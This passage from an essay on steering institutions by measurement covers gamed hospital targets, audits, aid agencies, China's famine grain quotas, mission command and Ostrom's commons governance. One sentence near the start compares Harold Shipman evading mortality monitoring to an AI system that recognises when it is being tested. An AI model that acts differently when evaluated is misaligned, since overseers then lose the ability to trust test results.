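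Hofstede's conditions can also stop holding once people know how a measure will be used. Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. An analysis of past records found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and Bevan and Hood argue that he would probably have stayed below the alarm threshold if he had known it. A test of an AI system has a similar weakness if the system can recognise the test.

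### What the remedies cost

An obvious remedy is to measure more things. Suppose the surgeon's hospital pays £45 per operation and £20 per hour of aftercare. An extra operation now earns her only £25 more than an hour on the ward, so she does five a day and the benefit returns to its highest level. This works if the hospital can observe real care, but if it can only record that she was on the ward, she may spend the hour answering email.

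Every added measure also takes staff time, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. In England, hospital star ratings combined about 50 measures, yet researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood say Holmström and Milgrom's model implies that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion when important work goes unmeasured. The British government tried several measures of money after broad money failed, but officials were still unsure which to follow.

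Changing the measures each year gives people less time to learn how to beat them. But it also makes years hard to compare, and managers have little reason to start a three-year improvement if the ministry may stop measuring it after one. If the ministry instead keeps the measure but bases next year's target on this year's result, a manager who does very well gets a harder target, so she may benefit from holding back. The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise Soviet factory director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. Researchers found the same effect, known as a ratchet, in British health cost targets in the 1990s. A single fixed target for everybody avoids the ratchet, but then the best hospitals gain nothing by staying above the target.

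Keeping the timing of measurement uncertain is a cheaper safeguard. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. If the government had chosen which period to count only after it had ended, hospitals would have had to keep waits short all year.

Random audits rely on the same uncertainty. Suppose false figures are worth £100,000 to a hospital and exposure would cost it £1 million. Cheating then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent, so auditors could visit a small share of hospitals and still deter the rest. But a large penalty is dangerous when many errors are innocent. If the ministry had fined all 19 trusts where the Audit Commission found errors, it would have punished 16 without evidence of deliberate misreporting.

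Bevan and Hood recommended more auditing and less predictable assessment, but they did not test either. Some evidence suggests that outsiders catch what insiders miss or ignore, since five of the nine trusts that improperly adjusted their waiting lists were discovered only after outside pressure. But auditors need to be independent. Soviet supervisors often knowingly accepted false figures because their own success depended on the same indicators. Even an honest audit finds only false figures, and the eye hospital's waiting times for new patients may all have been correct.

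Keeping the measures themselves secret goes further, but it conflicts with Lucas's advice. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence", because people respond predictably only to rules they understand. Secrecy makes a target harder for hospitals to game, but it also prevents them from pursuing what the ministry values. Bevan and Hood suggest being open about the procedure while leaving its result uncertain, as in a lottery. A ministry could publish its aims and how it chooses hospitals for inspection, without revealing which hospital it will inspect next.

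The remaining option is to rely more on professional judgement, which can take account of things that no target covers. Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, explain that people trust it partly because of professionals' training and ethics, and partly because somebody can question their reasons afterwards. In 2000 St George's hospital trust in London suspended its own heart and lung transplants after two series of bad results, before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre.

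But English doctors had wide discretion for decades before the star ratings, and long waits persisted throughout. Outsiders may also find it harder to discover bad care without published figures. National Health Executive, reporting on a study by the health data company Dr Foster, describes both gaming and how open data helped expose serious failings at the Mid Staffordshire trust.

Bevan and Hood therefore want inspectors to visit in person, partly at random, as well as study the figures. Visits are expensive, and professionals may present themselves well, but staff often tell inspectors things that the forms don't cover. In the United States and Australia, nursing home inspectors nearly always leave with a useful tip from staff. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, staff were distressed by very high death rates among children after heart surgery and did not try to hide the evidence.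 An inspector who had talked to them might have learned of the problem before it became a national scandal.

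## How have governments and agencies that steer by measurement fared?

If officials bend their work to suit whatever their superiors measure, a government might get more done by monitoring them less. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) studied Nigeria's civil service, using independent engineers' assessments to hand-code how much of each of 4,700 public projects was complete, and surveying how managers ran the organisations responsible. Project completion was higher in organisations that gave officials more discretion and lower in those that relied more on incentives and monitoring.

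The completion figures are fairly trustworthy because they come from engineers, not officials. The link between monitoring and completion is harder to interpret. Suppose ministers monitor only troubled organisations, which would otherwise complete 40 percent of their projects, while well-run ones complete 70 percent. If monitoring adds 10 percentage points wherever it is used, the monitored organisations will complete 50 percent and the others 70, so monitoring will seem to do harm although it helps. Rasul and Rogger allowed for other differences between organisations, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

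*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) tested whether the Nigerian result would hold in Ghana, which has a similar civil service. The researchers surveyed civil servants across 45 organisations and collected records of more than 3,600 tasks and projects. They found the same pattern, so the Nigerian result is unlikely to be due to chance. But Ghana's ministers, like Nigeria's, may monitor the organisations they worry about.

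The pattern also depends on the task. *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, a later version of the Ghana study, finds that incentives and monitoring are associated with more completed work when officials can define the task clearly beforehand. We would expect this from Hofstede's conditions for a working control loop. An official told to dig twenty wells knows what her superiors will count, while one drafting a water policy may spend her time on whatever they happen to ask about. Rasul and colleagues concluded only that stronger monitoring may backfire in some organisations.

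Neither study tests whether ministries do better when they use outcomes to correct their work. Monitoring an official is different from checking whether her wells give water. A ministry could check the wells and still let her decide how to dig them.

### Buying supplies in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, involving 600 officers in 26 districts who buy supplies for public offices. Normally a monitor in the Accountant General's office has to approve their purchases. The researchers shifted some of this authority to the officers and also tried offering them financial rewards for good performance. The researchers decided who got more freedom, so troubled offices didn't end up with more monitoring simply because they were troubled.

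Autonomy alone cut the prices offices paid by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Rewards had little effect overall but worked where the monitor approved purchases promptly. An officer can't do much about the price when her monitor delays every approval.

Bandiera and colleagues also found that purchasing officers with more autonomy spent more hours on purchasing, but this lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays. In an early draft, they explain that monitoring adds a second set of officials, who may serve the organisation's goals no better than the people they check. Shifting authority between the two groups can therefore help or harm, depending on which is worse. The same reform could have raised prices if the monitors had been honest and the purchasing officers corrupt.

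It might still do so in Punjab over a longer period. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a column on the experiment, warns that greater autonomy may attract dishonest people to the job. It recommends rigorous audits after purchases instead of prior approval, but the experiment did not test whether such audits would keep officers honest.

This result doesn't count against feedback, because approval before a purchase isn't feedback, any more than the interlocks in Wiener's signal box are. An audit afterwards is closer to feedback, because somebody compares the price the officer paid with what others paid, and the next purchase can be better. The rewards also responded to measured performance. The experiment shows that slow prior approval can be expensive, and that rewarding results works better when officers have enough freedom to improve them.

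### Aid projects

Auditors can compare the price of paper in two offices more easily than two attempts to reform a health ministry, and aid agencies often have to judge such reforms from thousands of miles away. The political scientist Dan Honig studied when aid agencies do better by letting field staff decide. His findings appear in a book, *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), and in an article with overlapping evidence, *When Reporting Undermines Performance*. According to Oxford Talks' *Navigation by judgment*, a summary of the book, he used data on more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies and eight paired case studies.

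Honig argues that headquarters cannot see much of the local information needed for good work, and that tight controls and preset numerical targets often keep field staff from using it. Discretion is especially valuable where conditions are unpredictable and success is hard to measure (MandE News' *Navigation by Judgment*). An agency can count how many children its nurses vaccinate, but success is harder to measure when it is helping a new government run its finances. If it counts training seminars instead, its staff may go on holding them after the minister who wanted them has lost his job.

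Honig compared how the success of strict and relaxed agencies changes as countries become less predictable, because the agencies differ in too many ways for a comparison of overall success to prove much. Suppose a strict agency's success rate falls 20 points, from 75 percent of projects in stable countries to 55 percent in unstable ones, while a relaxed agency's falls only 6, from 73 percent to 67. If the relaxed agency simply had better staff, they should have helped it in stable countries too.

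The design is sensible, but it covers only nine agencies, so it provides less evidence about management than the number of projects suggests. The success ratings also come largely from the agencies' own evaluations. Generous ratings would explain the result only if relaxed agencies were especially generous in unstable countries, which is possible because outcomes there are harder to check.

Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review by someone who had worked for several aid agencies, says Honig's book offers new evidence for an old insight. Honig does not recommend discretion everywhere. Honig (2019) calls too little control a risk as well, since field staff may not share the agency's aims.

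His comparison doesn't separate the effects of measurement, centralized decisions and political pressure. An agency under political pressure may collect figures mainly to reassure its funders, and may also make more decisions at headquarters. If its projects then fail, any of the three could be the cause. A field worker who visits a clinic, sees that nobody comes on market days and changes its opening hours is also using feedback, without having to send it to headquarters first.

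### Grain quotas and China's famine

From 1959 to 1961, famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in China, mostly in the countryside. The harvest fell by about 15 percent in 1959, and the state took a large share of it to feed the cities, build reserves and pay for imports. Yet *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) calculates that the countryside kept enough grain that year for about 2,300 calories per person per day, when only about 800 were needed to prevent mass deaths. So the famine must have depended on which regions kept the grain.

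Meng and colleagues blame part of China's Great Famine on how the state set grain quotas. Officials set each region's quota at the start of the year, based on estimates of what it would produce, and collected the grain after the autumn harvest. They then measured the harvest, but verifying the figures often took more than twelve months, so in practice a quota depended on harvests from two or more years earlier.

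They illustrate the danger with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets fixed quotas so that each place would get the same amount on average. The table gives their figures, rounded to whole tons, and adds a last row for a state that waits for the harvest and divides it equally.

| | Region A | Region B | City |
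|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 taken | 29 taken | 134 received |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Food in a bad year if the state adjusts | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Region A grows the most food but is the only place that goes hungry. In a bad year it loses 50 tons of its harvest, compared with 34 tons in region B, and the quota is not adjusted for either loss.

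The records also show that death rates were higher where the land produced more grain per person, but only during the famine. Officials exaggerated harvests in those years, so Meng and colleagues estimated the true harvests from weather, land and population. They worked out how much grain the government probably expected by taking each province's harvest from two years before and adding two years of growth at its recent rate.

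For example, a province that produced 300 kilograms per person, with output growing by 4 percent a year, would have an expected harvest of about 324 kilograms. If it produced 260, the gap was 64 kilograms. During the famine, each kilogram of this gap left people in the countryside with about 0.7 kilograms less food. A gap of 64 kilograms therefore left them with about 45 kilograms less, which is more than half of what Meng and colleagues think a person needs to survive for a year.

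Deaths rose with the gap between the quotas and the actual harvest. The estimates imply that if the two had matched everywhere, the death rate would have been about 10.3 per thousand, close to the 10.7 of the years just before the famine. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths to the rigid quotas, though they treat figures like these as illustrative.

Kasahara and Li (2019), in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, criticise this evidence for relying mainly on 19 provinces and not fully accounting for lasting differences between them. They collected county data and estimated how many excess deaths in 1960 each of several changes would have prevented.

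| If this had been the same in 1959 as in 1957 | Fewer excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest that the state took | 61% |
| Farm output | 45% |
| Procurement policy | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because several of these changes would have saved the same people. Kasahara and Li conclude that no single cause dominates. Procurement was already somewhat rigid in 1957, and their 27 percent estimates the harm from its becoming more rigid. Meng and colleagues compare actual procurement with a system that adjusts fully to each harvest, so the 27 percent does not directly correct their earlier 32 to 43 percent.

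### Would better feedback have prevented the famine?

To base its quota on the current harvest, a government would have had to know the size of that harvest, and the people who could report it had reasons to lie. Village leaders sometimes understated their crops to keep grain for their neighbours or themselves, and at other times exaggerated them to win favour or because they feared missing a target. Meng and colleagues point out that fixed quotas had one advantage here, because a leader could not change this year's quota by misreporting this year's crop.

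In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders that famine was possible, but the state still took a larger share of the grain that autumn. Mao and his followers did not believe reports of poor harvests. Mao had also cut the meetings of the small committee that decided such matters from two a week to six a year. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after many of the deaths had occurred.

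Historians still argue about how to divide the blame. Bramall (2012), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, describes a group who blame Mao and the party leadership and deny that bad weather or local officials' excesses can explain the scale of the deaths. If they are right, faster reports might have saved fewer people than the calculations suggest, because the leaders would have ignored the faster reports too.

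The county data offer better evidence that information mattered. Kasahara and Li found that rising grain exports increased deaths less in counties near railways and in counties with more Communist Party members. They think provincial governments could verify shortages there and adjust how much grain they took. These counties may have differed in other ways, since trains can also bring food, for example. But the comparison is close to a test of feedback, because all the counties had the same national leaders and differed in how easily someone could check their reports.

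Misreporting also continued after the famine. Pekingnology's *The rice that grew only on paper* describes Jianghua county in Hunan, which received a target of nearly 390,000 mu of rice (about 64,000 acres) under a 2020 policy and reported meeting it. Its subsidy records for 2024 show only about 238,000 mu. The subsidy depends on the area farmers say they planted, so they had little reason to understate it. Reporters for the state broadcaster exposed the false figures, but anyone comparing the two sets of records could have noticed the gap.

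### Policy trials in China

Accurate figures can also mislead a government if it collects them in unusual places. China's central government often tries a policy in a few localities before deciding whether to extend it nationwide, which looks ideal for planners who know little. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined how much the government learns from these trials.

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy experiments by 98 central ministries and commissions (Becker Friedman Institute's *Policy Experimentation in China*). In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), they found that most experiments took place in unusually favourable localities. In a 2021 version, they report that more than 80 percent were in places more economically developed than average. Local politicians also made extra efforts during the experiments that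 they did not repeat when the policies became national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it interpreted the results.

Suppose a policy raises incomes by 6 percent in rich counties and 1 percent in poor ones. If half the counties are rich, the average effect across the country is 3.5 percent. The government tries the policy in ten counties, eight of them rich, which would give an average of 5 percent. Local leaders who hope for promotion assign extra staff and money to the trial, which adds 2 points. The government sees an effect of 7 percent, twice the true one. If it tried the policy in a hundred counties, eighty of them rich, it would get the same wrong estimate and be more confident in it.

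Trials in favourable places can still be useful. A policy that fails in a rich county whose leaders are doing everything they can to help it will probably fail elsewhere too. But success there doesn't mean the policy will work equally well everywhere.

The government would struggle to discover this mistake by measuring again after it extends the policy, because no county would be left without the policy for comparison. If incomes rise by 3.5 percent more than in the year before, officials can't easily tell how much of that came from the policy and how much from a good year for exports. They would learn more by extending the policy to randomly chosen counties first, although the local leaders who had to wait might object.

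Wang and Yang's study comes closest of these to testing whether a government can learn from its own results. It shows that large-scale experimentation can mislead a government about its policies, but not that China would have chosen better policies without experiments. Officials would then have had to rely on theory or on the opinions of the same local leaders.

### Where measuring and correcting worked

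The eradication of smallpox is a clear success. The World Health Organization and national governments intensified their campaign in 1967. Health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, then searched again. They learned from each new case where they had missed somebody. The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977.

The disease suited this method because patients had a distinctive rash, no animal carried the virus, and symptoms usually appeared within about two weeks of infection. But the campaign relied on more than feedback. It needed an effective vaccine, and it used anticipatory control by drawing on knowledge of how the virus spread to vaccinate a patient's neighbours before they fell ill.

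England's star ratings for hospitals were a less complete success. Waits fell substantially, but some unmeasured care got worse. The next table compares both cases with the failures.

| Case | Could the centre observe the outcome? | Delay | Surroundings | Reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | Yes, from the rash | Weeks | The virus stayed much the same | Workers searched for cases themselves | Eradication |
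| English hospital waits | Waits, but much less of the care | Months | Fairly stable | Some hospitals falsified figures | Shorter waits, with some harm to other care |
| Aid in unstable countries | Often not | Varied with the project | Unpredictable | Field staff reported to distant headquarters | Strict agencies did worse |
| Chinese grain in 1959 | Yes, in principle | Two years or more | The harvest fell after years of growth | Local leaders lied in both directions | Famine |
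| Chinese policy trials | In the trial areas | Until the trial ended | Trial areas differed from the rest | Local leaders made extra efforts | Misleading lessons |

Grain is as easy to measure as almost anything a government cares about, yet the Chinese state still failed, so an observable outcome is not enough. It failed partly because it couldn't get figures that were both quick and reliable. It could take a village leader's word at once, or wait a year or more for a verified harvest figure. Smallpox workers avoided that choice by looking for patients themselves, and a railway let provincial officials do something similar for grain.

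The harm a delay does depends on how fast things change. China's harvest grew almost every year from 1949 to 1957, so planners could usually have estimated it fairly closely from a two-year-old figure and the recent trend. The same method became disastrous once the trend reversed. A planner who tests a slow system during calm years may therefore conclude that it works well.

We can't tell from these cases which condition matters most. The cases also differ in wealth, political freedom and the size of the task, which the table leaves out, and several conditions often fail together. For example, a dictatorship that punishes bad news is likely to get false reports and to act late on true ones. The governments and agencies in the aid and grain studies also made many decisions centrally, so their failures may be due as much to centralisation as to measurement.

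China's own remedy did not depend on meeting the conditions. After the famine, the government still fixed grain quotas in advance but took much less, cutting its share of the harvest from a peak of almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. It also began to import more grain than it exported. The harvest per person fell by 5 to 10 percent several times in later years, though never by as much as in 1959, and no famine followed. Planners still learned about bad harvests late, but the lower quotas left villages enough grain to survive them.

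## What do working institutions add to feedback?

China's lower grain quotas after the famine acted as a reserve that protected villages from errors feedback was too slow to correct. Other institutions act on forecasts, forbid some actions regardless of the figures, or let people on the spot decide. Each makes up for a particular weakness of feedback, but each also has a drawback.

### Stating the aim and leaving the means open

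Delay is a serious problem for an army headquarters because a battle can change completely while a report is on its way. In 1905 the American army told its officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive or when they couldn't foresee the circumstances. They should instead stress the objective and leave the means open. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, reprints this rule as an early version of what the army now calls mission command.

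The idea came largely from Prussia. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, Helmuth von Moltke, then acting chief of the Prussian general staff, was appalled in 1858 by how much paper his officers used for orders in a war game. He told them an order should contain only what the subordinate could not work out alone. He also thought a commander who keeps intervening takes on so much of other people's work that he cannot finish his own.

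The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* describes a fictional battle in which a lieutenant has orders to attack a hill at half past three, after a bombardment. She sees that the hill is deserted and reports this twice. Her company tells her to wait for the bombardment anyway, because a change would upset the battalion's timetable. Her platoon then captures the empty hill, and she reports that the mission is accomplished. Her superiors had accurate feedback in time, but she wasn't free to act on what she saw.

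Delegation only works if subordinates are competent, their commander trusts them, and they all understand the aim in the same way. The U.S. Army manual warns that this shared understanding is perishable, so people have to keep talking. The manual also recommends tighter control when many units must act together, as in a river crossing. Even armies that believe in delegation find it difficult. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, the general in charge of training and doctrine admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". The Australian Army Research Centre notes that the German army never applied it uniformly.

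Military manuals show what armies recommend, which is weak evidence that those recommendations work. The experiment with purchasing officers in Punjab is better evidence, at least for offices overseen by slow monitors.

### Many centres and several levels of rules

A general can take back the authority he delegates. The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom were more interested in systems where no single office holds all the authority to begin with. They called a political system polycentric if it has many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of one another. In a farming valley, for example, each village might run its own canals, while a district council settles disputes between villages and a court can overrule the council.

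Lewis and Aligica (2024), in *The Ostroms on self-governance*, trace part of this theory to Ashby. Vincent Ostrom had long conversations with him at Stanford in 1955 and 1956, and became convinced that a system of government must be at least as complex as whatever it governs. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety applied to politics. A ministry that imposes one fishing rule on a hundred different bays has too few responses to suit them all. If each bay makes its own rules, the coast has many more responses, and villages can copy rules that work in neighboring bays.

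In 1962 Ashby argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can reorganise itself. Something outside it, which he called alpha, has to make the change, and only the machine and alpha together can count as self-organising. But that larger system may also be set up wrongly, like Ashby's autopilot that tips the plane further over, and would then need another alpha. Lewis and Aligica also compare this series of alphas with the Ostroms' levels of rules.

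| Level | What the rules settle | In a fishing town |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | What people may do from day to day | Which boat fishes where this morning |
| Collective choice | How people change the operational rules | A yearly meeting that revises the list of sites |
| Constitutional | Who may make such decisions, and how | Who may vote at the meeting, and whether the town may make fishing rules at all |

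Fishers who dislike the results at one level of decision-making can change the rules at a higher level. This is second-order feedback because it corrects the feedback loop that produced the error. Elinor Ostrom described people who can't do this as "stuck in a single-tier world".

The evidence that Ashby influenced the Ostroms is strong on variety, since Vincent Ostrom called Ashby's theory "a basic foundation" of his own work. It is weaker on the levels of rules, where Lewis and Aligica rely more on the resemblance between Ashby's ideas and the Ostroms'. The Ostroms could have taken that idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who had distinguished levels of rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), rather than from Ashby.

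### The fishing sites of Alanya

From 1960, a growing number of net fishermen in Alanya, a town on the southern coast of Turkey, crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. According to SES Library, a collection of case studies, they took about 15 years to work out a solution, which Elinor Ostrom describes in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Every September the fishers draw lots for named sites, spaced so that no net blocks the next. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, so that all of them get a turn at the best sites as the fish migrate.

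To see why this helps, suppose two boats can each choose between a good site and a poor one. The table gives one boat's daily catch, which depends on where both boats go.

| This boat's site | Other boat at the good site | Other boat at the poor site |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 kg | 100 kg |
| Poor | 40 kg | 10 kg |

The boats do best if they split up, but each captain wants the good site. If the captains choose separately each morning, they can settle into a pattern in which each goes to the good site nine days out of ten and neither can gain by changing his habits. They then get in each other's way on 81 days out of a hundred, and each catches an average of 37 kilograms a day. If they take turns at the good site, each averages 70 kilograms a day.

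Taking turns also needs little policing, because a captain who cheats on his day at the poor site catches 30 kilograms instead of 40, as long as the other captain keeps to his turn. Kaivanto (2018) analyses lotteries for fishing sites with the same kind of game theory, and finds that they are fair and raise the total expected value of the fishery. A ministry that measured only the total catch would see 74 kilograms a day instead of 140 but wouldn't know why the catch was lower.

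However, a rule about where each boat fishes doesn't limit how much fish the town takes. FAO's *Strict access rules but no conservation* argues that local people may be prone to mistakes and only partly informed, so they may guard their waters carefully and still overfish them. Ostrom (1999) reported that groups around the world had devised workable rules but acknowledged that some had never solved the problem.

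*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) cites studies of irrigation in Nepal that challenge the assumption that governments always manage resources better than users do. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Nepalese farmers had long shared water successfully in systems they ran themselves. Their simple dams needed constant repair, so farmers near the dam depended on the labour of farmers further down. When the government built durable concrete dams, the engineers unknowingly removed this feedback loop, because the upstream farmers no longer needed that help and could take more than their share.

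Dietz (2003) compares two fisheries in Maine. Officials managed inshore groundfish such as cod from the top down, using models the fishers didn't believe, and the stocks declined. Lobster fishers had much more say in their rules, and their landings rose. But cod eat young lobsters, so the groundfish decline may have helped the lobster fishery. The comparison is only modest evidence for local rules.

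Polycentric government can also be slow. Vincent Ostrom linked Ashby's work to James Madison's plan for branches of government that can block one another. If every branch has a veto, the government can act only when they all agree. This protects people from a bad ruler, but it can stop the government from correcting a mistake.

### Acting on a forecast

Even a well-run village cannot use feedback to prevent its first flood. In 1953 a storm surge in the North Sea killed 307 people in England, and London later built the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river. Its operators use forecasts of the tide, the weather and the river's flow to close the gates hours before the peak, because it would be too late to act once the water was high in the city.

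Acting early leads to false alarms. If a closure costs C and a flood would cost L, closing is worthwhile on average when the chance of a flood is greater than C/L. For example, if a closure costs £100,000 in wear and delayed ships, and a flood would cost £1 billion, the operators should close the gates whenever the chance of a flood is above one in 10,000. Most closures will turn out to have been unnecessary, and a manager who set a target for reducing false alarms would make London less safe.

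The operators can at least check their forecasts, because gauges on the seaward side show how high the water came. But if a health ministry vaccinates people before a forecast epidemic and few fall ill, it can't tell from that alone whether the vaccine worked or the forecast was wrong.

People can also prepare for several futures without knowing which is likely. The U.S. Army manual advises senior commanders to spend their time on "branches and sequels" (alternative plans and plans for what comes next) and leave the details of the present battle to subordinates. Such planning takes time and training, and the enemy may still do something that none of the plans covers.

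### Keeping something in reserve

A reserve can help with disturbances that nobody foresaw, because planners don't need to know the cause of a disturbance to use it. In the entropy version of Ashby's law, a reserve counts as buffering.

Suppose a hospital keeps one operating theatre for emergencies. Patients arrive at random, and operations last an hour on average but vary widely. If the theatre is busy for a share u of the time, a standard formula gives an average wait of u/(1 − u) hours.

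| Share of time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours |

A manager who cuts idle time from 20 percent to 5 percent makes patients wait almost five times as long. But the cost of idle staff appears in the accounts every month, while the benefit appears only when several emergencies arrive together. A government that measures efficiency closely will therefore tend to cut its reserves.

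Banks have the same incentive. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agrees standards for national regulators, required banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. A bank with £100 billion of loans and £3 billion of shareholders' money can't repay everyone if it loses £4 billion. If it had £7 billion of shareholders' money, it could, whether the loss came from loans on houses, loans on ships or something regulators hadn't foreseen. Bankers object that this makes loans more expensive.

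The reserve also has to be as large as the official figures suggest. Silicon Valley Bank looked well capitalised by its official ratio before it failed in March 2023, partly because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not yet sold.

### Rules that hold whatever the figures say

All the additions so far leave a government free to do whatever seems likely to improve the outcome. That freedom is dangerous when officials are under pressure, their information may be false, or nobody can undo the harm. The European Convention on Human Rights therefore bans torture and inhuman treatment without exception, even in war.

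In 2002 police in Frankfurt were looking for a kidnapped boy who they thought might still be alive. They threatened the suspect, Magnus Gäfgen, with severe pain unless he told them where the boy was. He told them, but he had already killed the boy. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat had violated the Convention, although the police had been trying to save the boy's life. In another case, someone might die because the police obeyed the ban on such threats. The argument for keeping the ban is that officers who may make exceptions in an emergency will treat too many situations as emergencies.

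Fixed rules also limit how a government can respond. A few prohibitions may do little harm, but a long list can leave it with no good way to deal with something new.

Cohen's *Governance Legalism* compares Hayek with the social theorist Charles Sabel, who disagreed with him about how much to fix in advance. Both thought that no central authority knows enough to design complete solutions. Hayek concluded that the state should keep to abstract rules, such as those of property and contract, and let people pursue their own purposes within them. Sabel wanted people to revise rules as they learned. His model was a firm in which separate teams design the parts of a car, compare their work with rival designs, and propose changes to the whole. The teams have to explain their choices to one another, which can lead to new rules.

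Sabel's approach is better suited to designing a car than to banning torture. A team that chooses the wrong door handle can replace it next year, but a prisoner needs to know that the police can't revise the ban on the night they arrest him.

### Steps small enough to take back

Most policies break no fundamental right, but governments still can't be sure what effects those policies will have. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper advised governments to change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and watch for unwanted results. He called this piecemeal social engineering. It limits the damage from a mistake and makes the mistake easier to find. If a government changes schools, taxes and farms in the same year and incomes fall, it can't easily tell which change caused the fall. Popper also thought reformers should start with the most urgent evils,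 because people agree about those more readily than about an ideal society.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials already work in roughly this way, and are right to. To choose the best policy from scratch, an official would have to rank every value and predict the effects of every option. In practice she compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. She also doesn't have to settle what everyone wants. Lindblom pointed out that American liberals and conservatives could both support extending old-age insurance, liberals to expand federal welfare and conservatives to weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

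American Social Security grew in steps. It began in 1935, and Congress added benefits for widows and children in 1939 and for disabled workers in 1956. Congress could observe one extension before voting on the next. But people planned their retirements around the pensions, so each step became hard to reverse. Small steps are safest when a government can reverse them, and it may not know in advance whether it can.

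Some changes can't be made in small steps. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in 1967, because switching some vehicles before others would have caused collisions. Small steps from a bad policy may also never reach a good one. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only where existing policies are broadly satisfactory.

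### Is all of this feedback under another name?

A defender of feedback might accept all six additions and say that they are only more feedback. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *MCDP 6* makes this reply tempting, because it defines control as feedback about the effects of an action. A note in the manual credits Wiener with the idea.

Defenders of feedback control are largely right that delegation and polycentric governance are forms of feedback. An officer who changes her route when she finds the road blocked is using feedback, and so is a fishing town that revises its lottery for fishing spots. These arrangements create more feedback loops and put them closer to the people with the relevant knowledge. But this still rules out governing everything through one loop run from the capital, which is what planners usually have in mind. Small trials also use feedback, but somebody has to judge beforehand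 how much damage a trial could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Unlike feedback, forecasts, reserves and fixed rules work without an observed error. The Thames Barrier closes on a forecast, while the river is still low. A bank must have shareholders' money to absorb losses before it makes any, and the police must not torture a suspect even if every crime figure is getting worse.

A defender of feedback control can point out that people learned these precautions from past errors. London built its barrier after a flood, the Basel Committee raised its requirements after a crisis, and European governments wrote the Convention after the Second World War. This history is a good reason to keep records of disasters. But learning from past errors can produce an institution that no longer relies on feedback for its most important decision. The operators of London's barrier, for example, have to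 close the gates before the water reaches the city.

Some precautions also come before the first disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases in spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used them. Scientists first reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. If the ban counts as feedback because chemists learn from experiments, then so does any action by someone who has ever learned something, and the claim that feedback is enough no longer helps a government decide what to do. The Marine Corps manual doesn't use "feedback" that broadly, since it says that training and drills establish control "before the fact".

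### When the additions conflict

An institution can't simply adopt all six, because some conflict with others. Local discretion, for example, conflicts with equal treatment. Suppose a nurse moves a woman up the waiting list because she has begun to fall at home, while a nurse in the next town doesn't move a similar patient. Both nurses may have reasons, but the second patient can fairly complain that her treatment depended on where she lived.

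Critics of Sabel's approach share this worry. Cohen cites Lisa Alexander, who studied public housing reform in Chicago and doubted that decentralised arrangements would protect disadvantaged groups, and David Super, who argued that America needs central policymaking to deal with poverty. Sabel would make local officials explain their decisions to one another, which should expose some prejudice and carelessness. But if Hayek was right about tacit knowledge, this requirement will also put skilled people at a disadvantage when they can't explain how they know something. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may lose the argument to a colleague with poorer judgement but clearer records. A health service can reduce the conflict by guaranteeing everyone certain things, such as emergency treatment, and letting its nurses decide the order of the waiting list, though it still has to decide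 what to guarantee.

Forecasts can lead institutions to cut their reserves. If a hospital's flu forecasts are right nine winters out of ten, its managers will be tempted to staff the wards for the forecast and close the spare beds. This will save money in most years, but the hospital will run out of beds when a forecast is too low.

Vetoes can make a forecast useless by delaying the response to it. London's boroughs can argue between storms about when the Thames Barrier should close, but if each borough could veto a closure, the water might arrive before they agreed.

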